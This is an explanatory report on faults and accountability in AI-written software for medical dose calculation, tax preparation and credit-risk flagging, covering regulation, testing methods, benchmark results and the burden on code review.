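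A public website like WebbCalc couldn't use this route because anyone can open it. The prednisone calculator could meet the first condition as long as it stayed in one hospital, but a doctor who just sends colleagues a link would not meet the third.

The United Kingdom now has its own rules, but they also depend on a product's intended purpose, which a disclaimer doesn't change. Four of the insulin apps had disclaimers against relying on them for treatment. Huckvale and colleagues included these apps anyway, in line with guidance from the UK regulator, the MHRA, because a product advertised as a dose calculator has no other valid use. They concluded that dose calculators were almost certainly medical devices in both the US and Europe. None of the 46 apps appeared to have completed even basic steps such as registration, and most were still in the stores a year after the FDA published its guidance.

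These rules mainly concern people who supply software to others. Someone who builds a tracker for their own heart medication will probably never deal with a regulator, although they bear the whole risk.

### Has anyone been hurt?

There is no published case of an injury linked to clinical software written by an AI model. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026), in *The VIBE-HI framework*, looked at research up to February 2026 and found no such incident in the academic literature or in MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about medical device problems. None appears to have been reported since.

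They think the most likely reason is that such tools are new, since clinicians began publishing them only in 2025. Some already come close to treatment decisions. For example, ophthalmologists had an AI model write a formula for choosing laser eye surgery settings, using data from 1,268 eyes.

Another reason for caution about the lack of cases is that an injury would be hard to trace to AI-generated code. Somebody would have to realise that the dose was wrong, that it came from an app and that the app's code was at fault, and then find out who or what wrote the code. A company that sells a device has a legal duty to report serious problems with it, but a calculator that colleagues share as a link may have no manufacturer that anyone would think to contact. If a child got 660 mg instead of 300 mg, the hospital would most likely record that somebody had entered the wrong weight.

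## What can go wrong in tax calculation?

To check a tax program's answer, someone has to apply a large body of law to one taxpayer's circumstances. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, put US tax law at over 2,600 pages of statutes, or nearly 9,000 with Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regulations and rulings. Real returns would make good test cases, but they are private. Most tax software therefore has no readily available test oracle, meaning a way to determine the correct answer for a given test case.

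### Why the right figure is hard to establish

Part of the difficulty is that tax law can be ambiguous. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes a Korean rule about which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax benefits. When Korea changed the size limits in 2015, a transitional clause let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Lawyers can read the clause to mean either that a company over the new limits lost the status immediately after that date or that it kept the status for three more years.

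Bae compared both readings with the status that companies had reported each year. The readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and in 130 of those the reported status fitted the reading under which the company loses its status. This supports that reading but doesn't prove it. A programmer has to choose one reading, even when writing in a language built for tax law, and tests based on the same choice will pass whether or not it is correct.

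Rules also depend on each other. Thomson Reuters' *Calculations in worksheets for Publication 974, Premium Tax Credit* describes a circular case. A self-employed person can deduct health insurance premiums, which lowers their income. Their income affects the premium tax credit, which pays part of the premiums, and the credit affects how much of the premiums they can deduct.

Suppose a freelancer earns $40,000 before the deduction, the insurance costs $6,000, and the credit covers whatever the insurance costs beyond 8% of income. (The real percentage varies.) A program that goes through the rules once, in order, calculates a credit of 6,000 − 3,200 = $2,800 and a deduction of $3,200. But that deduction cuts the income to $36,800, so the credit should have been larger. Repeating the calculation until the figures stop changing gives a credit of about $3,037 and a deduction of about $2,963. The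 first program's credit is about $237 too low, and the user sees no sign that a step is missing.

Tax calculations can also go wrong when software misses yearly changes in the law. Bae applied the previous year's law to 2,000 invented US returns for 2013 to 2022, and the result was within $1 of the correct tax on only 8% of them. On half the returns, the tax was off by at least 1%. The median error was $151, which few taxpayers would notice.

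The newest figures can also be for the wrong year. The IRS publishes each year's amounts in the autumn before that year begins, so in March 2026, when people were filing for 2025, the latest amounts were for 2026. A model that searched the web for current thresholds could easily have used those by mistake. The law can even change after people have filed. In June 2026 Minnesota raised one of its refunds for 2025 by 14.88% and added a line to the form, according to Smith and Manuel (2026) in *Software News*, a blog for users of the tax program TaxSlayer.

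A program can also apply the law correctly to a user's wrong answer. TaxSlayer asks whether household income is below the federal poverty level, and its *How do I answer the question about my income* warns that a mistake there can make the program miscalculate the premium tax credit. Health Reform Beyond the Basics' *Tips to Avoid Unnecessary APTC Repayment* is devoted to two TaxSlayer questions that can cause people to be charged for credit repayments they don't owe. In an untrained operator's program, a model will have worded the questions, and probably nobody will write a guide to them.

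### Faults in software that people wrote

For the 2005 tax year, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, Nina Olson, tried several free filing programs on four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report that several of the programs had no question about it, so these taxpayers would have missed the benefit.

TaxSlayer's developers publish a list of confirmed faults. At the start of September 2026, more than four months after the filing deadline for 2025 returns, Smith and Manuel still listed a fault that assigned a loss to the wrong spouse on Form 8379. Couples use this form to recover one spouse's share of a joint refund that the government took to pay the other's debts. The fault could change that share even if the couple's total tax is right. An older fault blocked eligible people from claiming health insurance credits, according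 to a 2017 list cited in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

The best-documented faults are in OpenTaxSolver, a free, open-source tax program. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested its versions for 2018 to 2021 by comparing pairs of invented taxpayers. Some tests covered the earned income tax credit, which goes to people on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, married couples filing jointly couldn't get the credit if their income was over $56,844, so claiming it shouldn't have changed their tax result. In the 2020 version, it changed the result in every one of about 18,000 tests, apparently because the program didn't check the income limit.

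Married people who filed separately were also ineligible in 2020, yet the program let them benefit from the credit in about four fifths of the tests. The 2021 version still had the faulty code but passed the equivalent test, because the law had changed to let these people claim the credit.

A third fault let taxpayers gain from having smaller medical expenses, which are deductible only above 7.5% of income. It appeared in 15 of about 36,000 tests of the 2020 version and in about 5,500 of 27,000 tests of the 2021 version. Someone who tried a hundred returns on the 2020 version would most likely have missed it.

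The versions for 2018 and 2019 passed every test, so later updates seem to have introduced the faults. The faults mainly affect people who rely on the program because they don't know the rules. An accountant wouldn't have entered the earned income credit for an ineligible couple.

### Testing without knowing the right tax

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found these faults with metamorphic tests, which don't require working out the correct tax for anybody. With the help of tax experts, they wrote 16 relations that should hold between similar taxpayers, for example that a blind taxpayer never does worse than an otherwise identical sighted one. Their tool then generated random pairs of taxpayers and looked for pairs that broke a relation.

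A relation can be true and still miss a serious fault. In 2024, a single person paid 10% on taxable income up to $11,600 and 12% on the next part, up to $47,150. Someone with $20,000 of taxable income therefore owed

0.10 × 11,600 + 0.12 × 8,400 = 1,160 + 1,008 = $2,168

A faulty flat-rate program might charge 12% on all income. A faulty top-rate program might apply the rate of the highest bracket a person reaches to their whole income, charging 10% of the total if it is $11,600 or less and 12% of the total if it is more. Both programs return $2,400 for this taxpayer, which is $232 too much.

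The obvious relation is that tax never falls as income rises. Both faulty programs satisfy it at every income in these two brackets. More demanding comparisons distinguish them.

| What the tester compares | Correct program | Flat-rate program | Top-rate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on $20,000, then on $30,000 | $2,168, $3,368 | $2,400, $3,600 | $2,400, $3,600 |
| Extra tax per extra dollar between $5,000 and $10,000 | 10 cents | 12 cents | 10 cents |
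| Extra tax per extra dollar between $20,000 and $30,000 | 12 cents | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| Extra tax when income rises from $11,600 to $11,601 | 12 cents | 12 cents | $232.12 |

Comparing the slopes on either side of the threshold catches the flat-rate program, because its slope is the same on both sides. The top-rate program passes that check but fails at the threshold itself, where one more dollar of income adds about $232 of tax. In the correct program, crossing the threshold changes only the rate on the next dollar.

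Neither check catches a program that still uses the 2023 threshold of $11,000. The tax it calculates rises at the right rate at the incomes in the table and doesn't jump at $11,600, but the program incorrectly charges $2,180 on an income of $20,000. Metamorphic tests detect structural errors well but are poor at finding wrong constants, which matters in tax software because the constants change every year.

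Writing the relations also requires legal knowledge. A parent with very low earnings gets a larger earned income credit as they earn more, so a correct program can show a smaller final bill on a higher income. A tester who assumed that a higher income never lowers the final bill would report a fault that isn't there. Models have made mistakes when writing relations too. Srinivas, Das and colleagues (2023), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 up to two worked examples and asked it to translate 33 tax properties into formal logic. It made one or two mistakes per property on average. Newer models would surely do better, but an untrained operator would still find it hard to recognise a wrong relation.

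### Synedrion

Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues built Synedrion, the best-known system that combines model-written tax code with metamorphic tests, and presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026. It divides the work among five agents. A tax expert agent turns IRS publications into structured data and writes a specification for each function. Two coder agents write the code, and a senior coder agent reviews it and sends it back if it doesn't meet the specification. A metamorphic agent then tests the result and reports any violations for repair.

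The metamorphic agent uses what the researchers call higher-order tests, which compare rates of change across three or more inputs. Some check that the rate changes at a threshold, and others check that the result stops changing once a taxpayer reaches a cap. For example, the American Opportunity Tax Credit covers all of the first $2,000 of education expenses and 25% of the next $2,000, so the credit should rise more slowly once expenses pass $2,000 and stop rising when it reaches $2,500.

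The researchers tested programs in six areas of tax law against a reference program they had written for 2021. The hardest area was retirement and pension payments. Each set-up produced ten programs, and the table shows the share of test cases in that area that the worst of the ten passed.

| Model | Working alone, step by step | Agents, no metamorphic tests | With pairwise tests | With higher-order tests |
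|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 78% | 86% | 93% |

In the paper's main comparison, a team of small models scored 45%, while the larger models working alone scored 9% to 15%. That gain came before any metamorphic testing, so it reflects the division of labour, especially the tax expert's specifications. The tests then added another 15 to 24 percentage points, but they roughly quadrupled the amount of text the models processed in the hardest area. All three models are now old, and even 93% means that the worst program got one test case in 14 wrong.

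The higher-order relation printed as the paper's main example doesn't reject a flat tax rate, although the researchers write that it does. It takes a lower income and two higher ones, calculates the extra tax per extra dollar from the lower income to each of the higher ones, and requires the two rates to differ by less than 0.12. A program that charges a flat 12% passes, because both rates are 0.12 and the difference is zero.

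The paper later describes a test that does catch this error. It uses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, because the 2021 rate rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525. The average tax rate on income between $35,000 and $48,000 must be higher than the average rate on income between $35,000 and $40,525. Software that applies a flat rate fails because the two averages are equal.

However, the top-rate program passes this test. It charges $4,200 on $35,000 and $10,560 on $48,000, so it takes an average of 49% of the extra $13,000, which is more than 12%. The correct average is about 18%. An upper limit of 22% would catch the fault, since nobody in this range pays more than that on an extra dollar. This gap in the test matters because the researchers report that models made the same mistake when asked to calculate tax from progressive brackets. These are problems with the printed examples, and the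 agent's real tests may have been stricter, since they did improve the programs.

### How well do current models write tax code?

A model can fill in a tax return and do the sums itself, or it can write a program that calculates returns. Results for one task don't carry over to the other.

*Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of whether language models can write the yearly update to tax software. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked for code for the 2021 brackets, deductions and earned income credit. Each model wrote ten candidates, and a ranking method chose among them. Without the 2020 program as a starting point, the top choices were right on 0% to 2% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 43% to 100% for GPT-4, depending on the calculation. With the 2020 program, the ranges were 21% to 100%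 for GPT-3.5 and 48% to 100% for GPT-4.

One candidate program paired tax brackets with the wrong rates and could count the deduction for blindness twice. It still scored 0.972 on a measure of similarity to the reference code, compared with 0.977 for a correct candidate. All the candidates were therefore also run, and those whose outputs agreed with the majority were ranked higher. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when most of them misread a rule in the same way.

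Models have improved a lot since then. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave newer models official tax forms and instructions, along with a skeleton program with an empty function for each box to calculate. The finished programs covered 26 federal and state forms. The researchers scored them on returns that accountants had written, and counted a return as correct only if every box was right. They gave the models separate returns with known answers for debugging.

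| Model, 2025 returns | Fills in returns itself | Same, with web search | Writes a program in one attempt | Program after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 62.5% | 95% |

Programs did better than models filling in returns directly in most cases, but Opus 5.5 filling in returns with web search beat the program it wrote on its first attempt. The paper gives the number of test returns as 51, but the 2025 percentages fit 40 returns for the programs and 50 for direct filling, so the comparison is approximate.

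Debugging sometimes made the programs less accurate. On 2024 returns, GPT-6's first program got everything right and Opus 5.5's got 92% right, but after debugging they fell to 86% and 76%. The returns used for debugging reached only 44% of the program's branches, the alternative routes that code can take for different taxpayers, so a repair may have fixed one case and broken others. Opus 5.5's first attempt for 2025 was much weaker. This may be because Congress changed several rules that year, including the cap on deducting state and local taxes, and a model may have learned the older rules better.

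The one-attempt column best matches the situation of an untrained operator, who has no returns with known answers to debug against. Such an operator is also unlikely to supply a skeleton with a function for every box. Even GPT-6's perfect score doesn't rule out faults, because the test returns reached only about 73% of the branches, and a fault in the rest wouldn't have affected the score.

Han and colleagues also took 50 of Opus 5.5's functions and had a coding agent either prove that each matched the reference program or find an input where they differed. The agent proved that 43 matched. Six of the seven differences were mistakes by Opus 5.5. In one, the code for a Virginia form looked up the spouse's date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data ended with a colon. The program found no date and continued, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. Older couples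 lost an exemption as a result, but a test with a younger couple would still pass.

In the seventh case, the human-written reference was wrong. It used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions, so a model that followed the instructions would have lost marks.

Bae ran into the same problem with TAXSIM, a long-established US tax calculator. Programs written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, the main model in the study, matched TAXSIM to within $1 on 95% to 97% of the 2,000 invented returns, depending on which legal texts the model had. For 2013 to 2017, the programs written with the best set of texts differed from TAXSIM on only 52 returns, all in a range where a tax exemption shrinks as income rises. The law and the programs both reduce the exemption in steps of $2,500 of income, but TAXSIM approximates the steps with a smooth line. Its results therefore differed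 from the programs' by $2 to $52, and the programs were closer to the law.

The high averages also hide a fault that would be serious for the people it affected. The alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation for some taxpayers with higher incomes or large deductions, was due on only 84 of the 2,000 returns. Programs written from the statute alone, without that year's IRS amounts, scored 95% overall but matched TAXSIM on just 46% of those 84 returns.

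### Who pays for a wrong return?

In the United States, the taxpayer bears most of the cost of errors in tax software. If a program understates somebody's tax by $1,000, they owe the $1,000 plus interest, and possibly a penalty, normally 20% of the shortfall. If it overstates the tax, they have to notice the mistake and claim the money back in time.

Blaming the software is a weak defence against tax penalties. In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the US Tax Court held that misusing tax software, even by accident, doesn't excuse a taxpayer from accuracy penalties. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues take this to cover errors caused by bugs too, which goes a little further than the ruling's wording about misuse. A taxpayer who entered everything correctly and could prove that the program was at fault might escape the penalty but would still owe the tax.

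A paid preparer can face separate penalties for taking an unreasonable position on a client's return, so a bookkeeper who uses a home-made calculator has a reason to check it. But the client still owes any unpaid tax and may have to seek compensation from the bookkeeper for other losses.

Software makers usually bear the least of the cost of an error. Some commercial makers promise to cover penalties and interest caused by their calculation errors, but not the tax itself. Free programs generally come with no guarantee, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues note that people on lower incomes are more likely to use them. People who have an AI model write their tax calculator are both the maker and the taxpayer, so they can't recover the money from anyone else.

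## What can go wrong in software that flags credit risk?

Software that flags credit risk labels someone other than its user. The applicant normally sees neither the program nor the data, and may learn of the flag only through a refusal letter. People who have a model write their tax calculator can at least see the figure and question it.

A lender can ask a language model to judge each application, or have it write a program that handles every application by fixed steps. When the model judges applications itself, it may decide the same case differently on different days, and nobody can trace a mistake to a line of code. A program repeats its mistakes exactly, so a tester can reproduce them and find the faulty line.

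### From account data to a stated reason

Suppose a small lender asks a model for a program that flags applicants as "high risk" if they made at least two payments 60 or more days late in the past 24 months. One applicant, Ana Silva, paid 60 or more days late once last year and once 25 months ago. Only last year's late payment counts, so the program shouldn't flag her, but a single fault at almost any step can make it do so.

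| Step | What the program should do | Typical fault | What happens to Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data | Read when each payment was due and when it arrived | It treats a missing payment date as "never paid" | A payment she made on time counts as late |
| Matching | Collect her accounts and nobody else's | It compares only names | Another Ana Silva's late payment counts as hers |
| Rule or score | Count late payments in the past 24 months | It counts back from a fixed date, not today's | The payment from 25 months ago still counts |
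| Threshold | Flag two or more late payments | It flags one or more | Last year's payment is enough |
| Decision | Use the current flag | It keeps the old flag after someone corrects the data | The lender refuses her on facts it knows are wrong |
| Stated reason | Print the fact that led to the refusal | It takes the next entry in a list of reasons | Her letter blames her income |

Many lenders use a score instead of a rule like this. The program gives points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a cut-off. If the lender doesn't supply the points, the model has to make them up, and there is no specification to judge them against.

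Software written by people has both made false matches and missed real ones. In one case of false matches, the credit bureau TransUnion labeled people on their credit reports as a "potential match" to a US government list of people whom businesses must not deal with. Its software compared only first and last names. More than 8,000 people were part of the resulting lawsuit, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez Case Reaches Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2023). The Supreme Court held that over three quarters of them had no standing to sue for damages, because TransUnion hadn't sent their misleading reports to anyone.

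Equifax, another bureau, had the opposite problem, because its software matched records too strictly. When Equifax deleted a debt after a dispute, the software generally kept it from returning only if the new record matched the old one almost exactly in certain fields. If a collector sold the debt and the buyer reported it again, it could reappear, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) against the company by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. An operator who tries a program on ten invented applicants is unlikely to include two people with the same name or a debt that has been sold.

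The final text can also be wrong when the data are right. The CFPB found that Equifax had told about 50,000 people that their bankruptcies were "discharged" when they had been "dismissed". A discharge releases someone from debts, whereas a dismissal closes the case without doing so. Some of Equifax's letters said both that an entry was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it.

### How a small error rate spoils many flags

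Suppose a larger lender has 1,000,000 accounts, and 20,000 of them meet its rule for a flag. Its program flags all 20,000, but a fault in its matching makes it also flag 0.5% of the other 980,000.

wrong flags = 0.005 × 980,000 = 4,900

share of flags that are wrong = 4,900 ÷ (20,000 + 4,900) ≈ 0.197

About a fifth of all flags are wrong, although the program gives the right answer for 99.5% of accounts. The fault affects a small share of the accounts that don't meet the rule, but there are so many of these that it produces many wrong flags alongside the 20,000 correct ones. The share of wrong flags rises when fewer accounts meet the rule. If only 2,000 did, the same fault would wrongly flag 4,990 others, and 71% of flags would be wrong.

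A tester is more likely to find a wrong flag by checking flagged accounts than by checking accounts at random. A random sample of 100 accounts has about a 39% chance of including at least one wrong flag, while a sample of 20 flagged accounts has an almost 99% chance. The tester still has to work out the right answer from the original records, because a wrong flag looks the same as a correct one.

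Checking flagged accounts can't reveal the ones a program missed. If a different fault made the program miss 1,000 of the 20,000 accounts it should flag, they would be scattered among 981,000 unflagged accounts, or about one in every 981.

In this example, a flag is "wrong" if it breaks the lender's own rule, which somebody can check. A flag that follows the rule can still be a bad prediction of whether the customer will repay.

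### Code that treats men and women differently

A program can also correctly apply an unlawful rule, such as one that treats women as riskier than men. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) tested whether models write such rules. They had GPT-4o write 100 functions for each prompt that sorted people into good and bad credit risks, then ran the functions on the German Credit dataset, which contains nine facts about each of 1,000 people, including age, sex, job, savings and loan size.

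The test is counterfactual, meaning it changes one fact and leaves the rest alone. The researchers ran a woman's record through the function, then ran it again with only her sex changed to male. If the result changed, the function had treated her differently because of her sex. Like the metamorphic tests for tax software, this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, which here would be whether she repaid.

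A function counted as biased if the change altered the results of at least 10% of people. The code bias score is the share of functions that counted as biased, so 30 biased functions out of 100 give a score of 0.30. The score for sex depended heavily on the prompt.

| What the prompt told GPT-4o | Code bias score for sex |
|---|---|
| Use all nine attributes | 0.62 |
| Choose the attributes you think are essential | 0.21 |
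| First work out what a credit decision needs, then choose | 0.01 |
| The same, with the added information that sex is a protected attribute | 0.00 |

The 0.62 is weak evidence of what GPT-4o would do by default, because the prompt required it to use sex as an input. But a small lender could easily give the same instruction by accident if it uploaded a spreadsheet with a column for sex and asked for a program that uses all the columns. The 0.21 is better evidence of the model's default behavior. Google's Gemini scored 0.32 with the prompt that produced the 0.21, and GPT-4o scored 0.05 when it could search the web.

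The scores for age were much higher, at 0.85 when the model had to use every attribute and 0.94 when it could choose. Age had five groups and sex only two, so a change of age had more chances to alter the result. Chen and colleagues treat only sex as protected in lending, although the EU charter and the German law they cite also cover age. US law lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or older. Points that a model made up have no statistical basis, so a lender could break the law by using a function that the study wouldn't count as a problem.

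The researchers also tried four ways to reduce the bias, starting from the prompt that scored 0.21. Showing the model three functions that had already passed the test lowered the score to 0.15. Asking the model to reason about which attributes were necessary lowered the score to 0.10, and combining the examples with reasoning lowered it to zero. A team of three agents also brought the score to zero. One agent wrote the function, another audited it using the measured share of changed results, and a third revised it up to five times.

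The methods differed more on a harder task, predicting from census data whether someone earned over $50,000. The score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.92 with examples, 0.89 with reasoning, 0.47 with the team of agents and 0.06 with examples and reasoning together. But just telling the model which attribute was protected produced a score of zero for every attribute on all three of the study's datasets. The more elaborate methods therefore add little for an operator who knows which attributes the law protects. An operator who doesn't know can't choose the right examples or tell the auditor what to measure.

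A score of zero is also weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, because a function still counts as unbiased if changing people's sex changes the result for 90 of the 1,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no theory determines the right threshold. They adapted theirs from a US hiring guideline, which compares success rates between groups rather than counting changed results. The test would also pass a function that rejects everybody, or one that ignores sex but penalises part-time work, which more women than men do.

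GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the paper doesn't specify the Gemini version. A current agent might leave out sex without any prompting, but these results can't establish that.

### Equifax's fixed date

Credit software went wrong on a large scale before AI models wrote much code. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The server then used a fixed date instead of the current one to work out some facts about people's histories, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a summary by the regulator CFPB, describes the cause as "test code" that Equifax had put into the live system.

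Programmers often fix the date in a test so that the result doesn't vary from day to day. If live software uses the same line of code, the fixed date falls further behind the real one each day. Suppose the date was fixed at 1 January 2022 and a score counted late payments from the previous 24 months. On 20 March 2022, a late payment from 10 February 2020 would be 25 months old and should no longer count, but the program would still include it.

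The CFPB says the fault ended on 8 April, while Equifax (2022) says 6 April. In those three weeks, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. About four million people had an incorrect score or incorrect underlying data, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

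Equifax pointed out that most scores didn't shift and that a shift doesn't necessarily change a lender's decision. That is true, because a score matters most near a cut-off. If a lender requires 620, a fall from 780 to 755 may make no difference, while a fall from 625 to 615 means a refusal. But applicants had no easy way to notice a shift, because the information in their credit reports was unchanged and checking a report for mistakes wouldn't have revealed it.

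Correcting past decisions depended on the companies that had made them. Equifax notified lenders and insurers by the summer of 2022 and offered to reimburse those that corrected a customer's interest rate or premium. This did not help people who had been denied a loan. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that "dozens" of companies made such corrections and that Equifax settled with New York for $725,000.

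The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025, though the penalty also covers failures in how it handled disputes. The order requires Equifax to review any system change it can reasonably expect to materially affect people's files or reports, and to monitor the results. In August 2026, a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement in which Equifax denies wrongdoing but will pay $100 million. That is $25 for each of the four million people before legal fees, but only those who file a valid claim will share the money. A hearing on final approval is due on 22 January 2027, according to Kiplinger's *Equifax $100 Million Settlement Over Credit Score Error*.

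Repairing the code may not be enough to correct people's files. Another Equifax fault from the same month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but took until at least November to remove the duplicates.

### What US law adds to the specification

The lender in the first example specified only when to flag somebody. The law adds requirements that the lender may never have thought to mention, and a program that ignores them is defective even if every flag follows the lender's rule.

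The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A single error therefore doesn't automatically break the law, but releasing code without adequate checks can. The duty applies to businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports to others. A lender that flags applicants only for its own use generally isn't covered, but someone who builds a screening app and sells its flags to several lenders could be covered without realising it.

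People can also dispute the information a bureau holds about them. The bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. The software then has to update every score and flag that used the old information. The right to dispute is little help with errors like the Equifax scoring fault, where the entry is correct but the calculation is wrong.

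When US lenders refuse credit, which the law calls an adverse action, they must also follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or say how to request them. "Your score was too low" isn't enough. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and explain the right to dispute the report.

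Code that stops at the first check an applicant fails is common and can break this rule. Suppose a program checks income, then late payments, then time in the current job. An applicant who is $10 short on income and has missed six payments will get a letter about income. The refusal may be right, but the letter leaves out the missed payments, so the applicant may try to fix the wrong problem.

### Does the EU AI Act cover simple code?

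The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. The credit category covers only individuals, so it excludes programs that score companies. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

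Systems are exempt from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of software that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end, which isn't high-risk because it evaluates nobody. By analogy, a reminder that a loan payment is due next week might be exempt. A "high risk" label on a loan applicant almost certainly wouldn't be, because it evaluates the applicant and a loan officer is likely to act on it.

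All of this applies only if the program is an "AI system", which under the Act must infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs. Recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", as Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) reports. Privacy World's *The Reality of What an AI System Is* (2025) interprets the Commission's guidelines on the definition as excluding spreadsheets and manually programmed scripts.

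This wording doesn't fit model-written code well. If the lender chose the rule about two late payments and the model only turned it into code, a person defined the rule, and the program is very probably outside the Act. If the lender typed "flag risky applicants" and the model made up a points system, no person defined the rules, so someone could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. But the finished program only adds up points and infers nothing when it runs, so it probably doesn't meet the main definition of an AI system, even though an AI system wrote it.

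Programs that calculate their own points from the lender's past loans are harder to classify. They often use a statistical method called logistic regression. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* says the guidelines exclude some uses of regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression is covered when it helps to make decisions about people. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no clear logic behind which examples count as AI systems and which don't. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts may settle the question differently.

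The ICCL's reading seems better for credit scoring, because a program that learns from past loans which applicants to refuse does what the high-risk category describes. Excluding such programs would also leave much of conventional credit scoring outside the Act. A program outside the Act must still comply with other law, including EU data protection rules on fully automated decisions and, in some cases, product liability.

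An untrained operator may not know which kind of program they have. A request for "a credit score based on our old loans" could produce a fixed list of points or a regression that updates itself every month, and both would show the loan officer the same number.

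## Can human or automated review catch the faults?

Anyone who can read code could open the lender's program and see whether it contains a fixed list of points or a regression. A code reviewer, whether a person or a model, normally sees a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, and the author's description of what the change is for. The reviewer checks whether the steps make sense, what happens with odd inputs and whether the change could break something elsewhere, then approves it or sends it back with comments.

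### What a reader can see in the code

A reviewer could miss that the tax program still uses the 2023 threshold of $11,000 for 2024. The correct threshold is $11,600, but the code looks equally tidy with either number, so the reviewer has no particular reason to check the line that sets it. A careful reviewer would notice if the program charged 12% on all income, because that mistake is in the steps of the calculation.

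To catch a wrong figure in tax software, a reviewer has to look up the correct one. A full tax program contains many figures, and checking them all would repeat much of the author's research. A comment beside a figure, such as "2024 threshold", makes checking it seem less necessary. A rule that the model left out is even harder to spot, because there is no line of code to check.

### A company that doubled its output

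Careful reading also takes time, and models now produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for coding tools without usage limits.

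| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In a difference-in-differences comparison with colleagues, a developer's output rose by an estimated 12% or so when they started using AI and kept growing with use. The main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times, less than the raw doubling, which also includes company-wide trends. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

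The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, and nearly all of that decline was in reviews with written comments. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This looks more like reviewers running out of time than finding nothing wrong, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

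None of this was visible in the usual measures of quality. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts also fell slightly. He et al. point out that the merge rate means little once the company has changed who approves merges.

The revert figures need some arithmetic. The researchers estimate that a developer at April 2026 levels of AI use opens 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. If 5 in every 100 pull requests were reverts to begin with (an invented figure), then

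before: 5 ÷ 100 = 5%

after: (5 × 1.4) ÷ (100 × 1.8) = 7 ÷ 180 ≈ 3.9%

The share of changes that developers undo falls by about a fifth, yet they now undo seven where they used to undo five. The share is the better guide to the quality of each change, but the number of bad changes matters more to customers who depend on the software.

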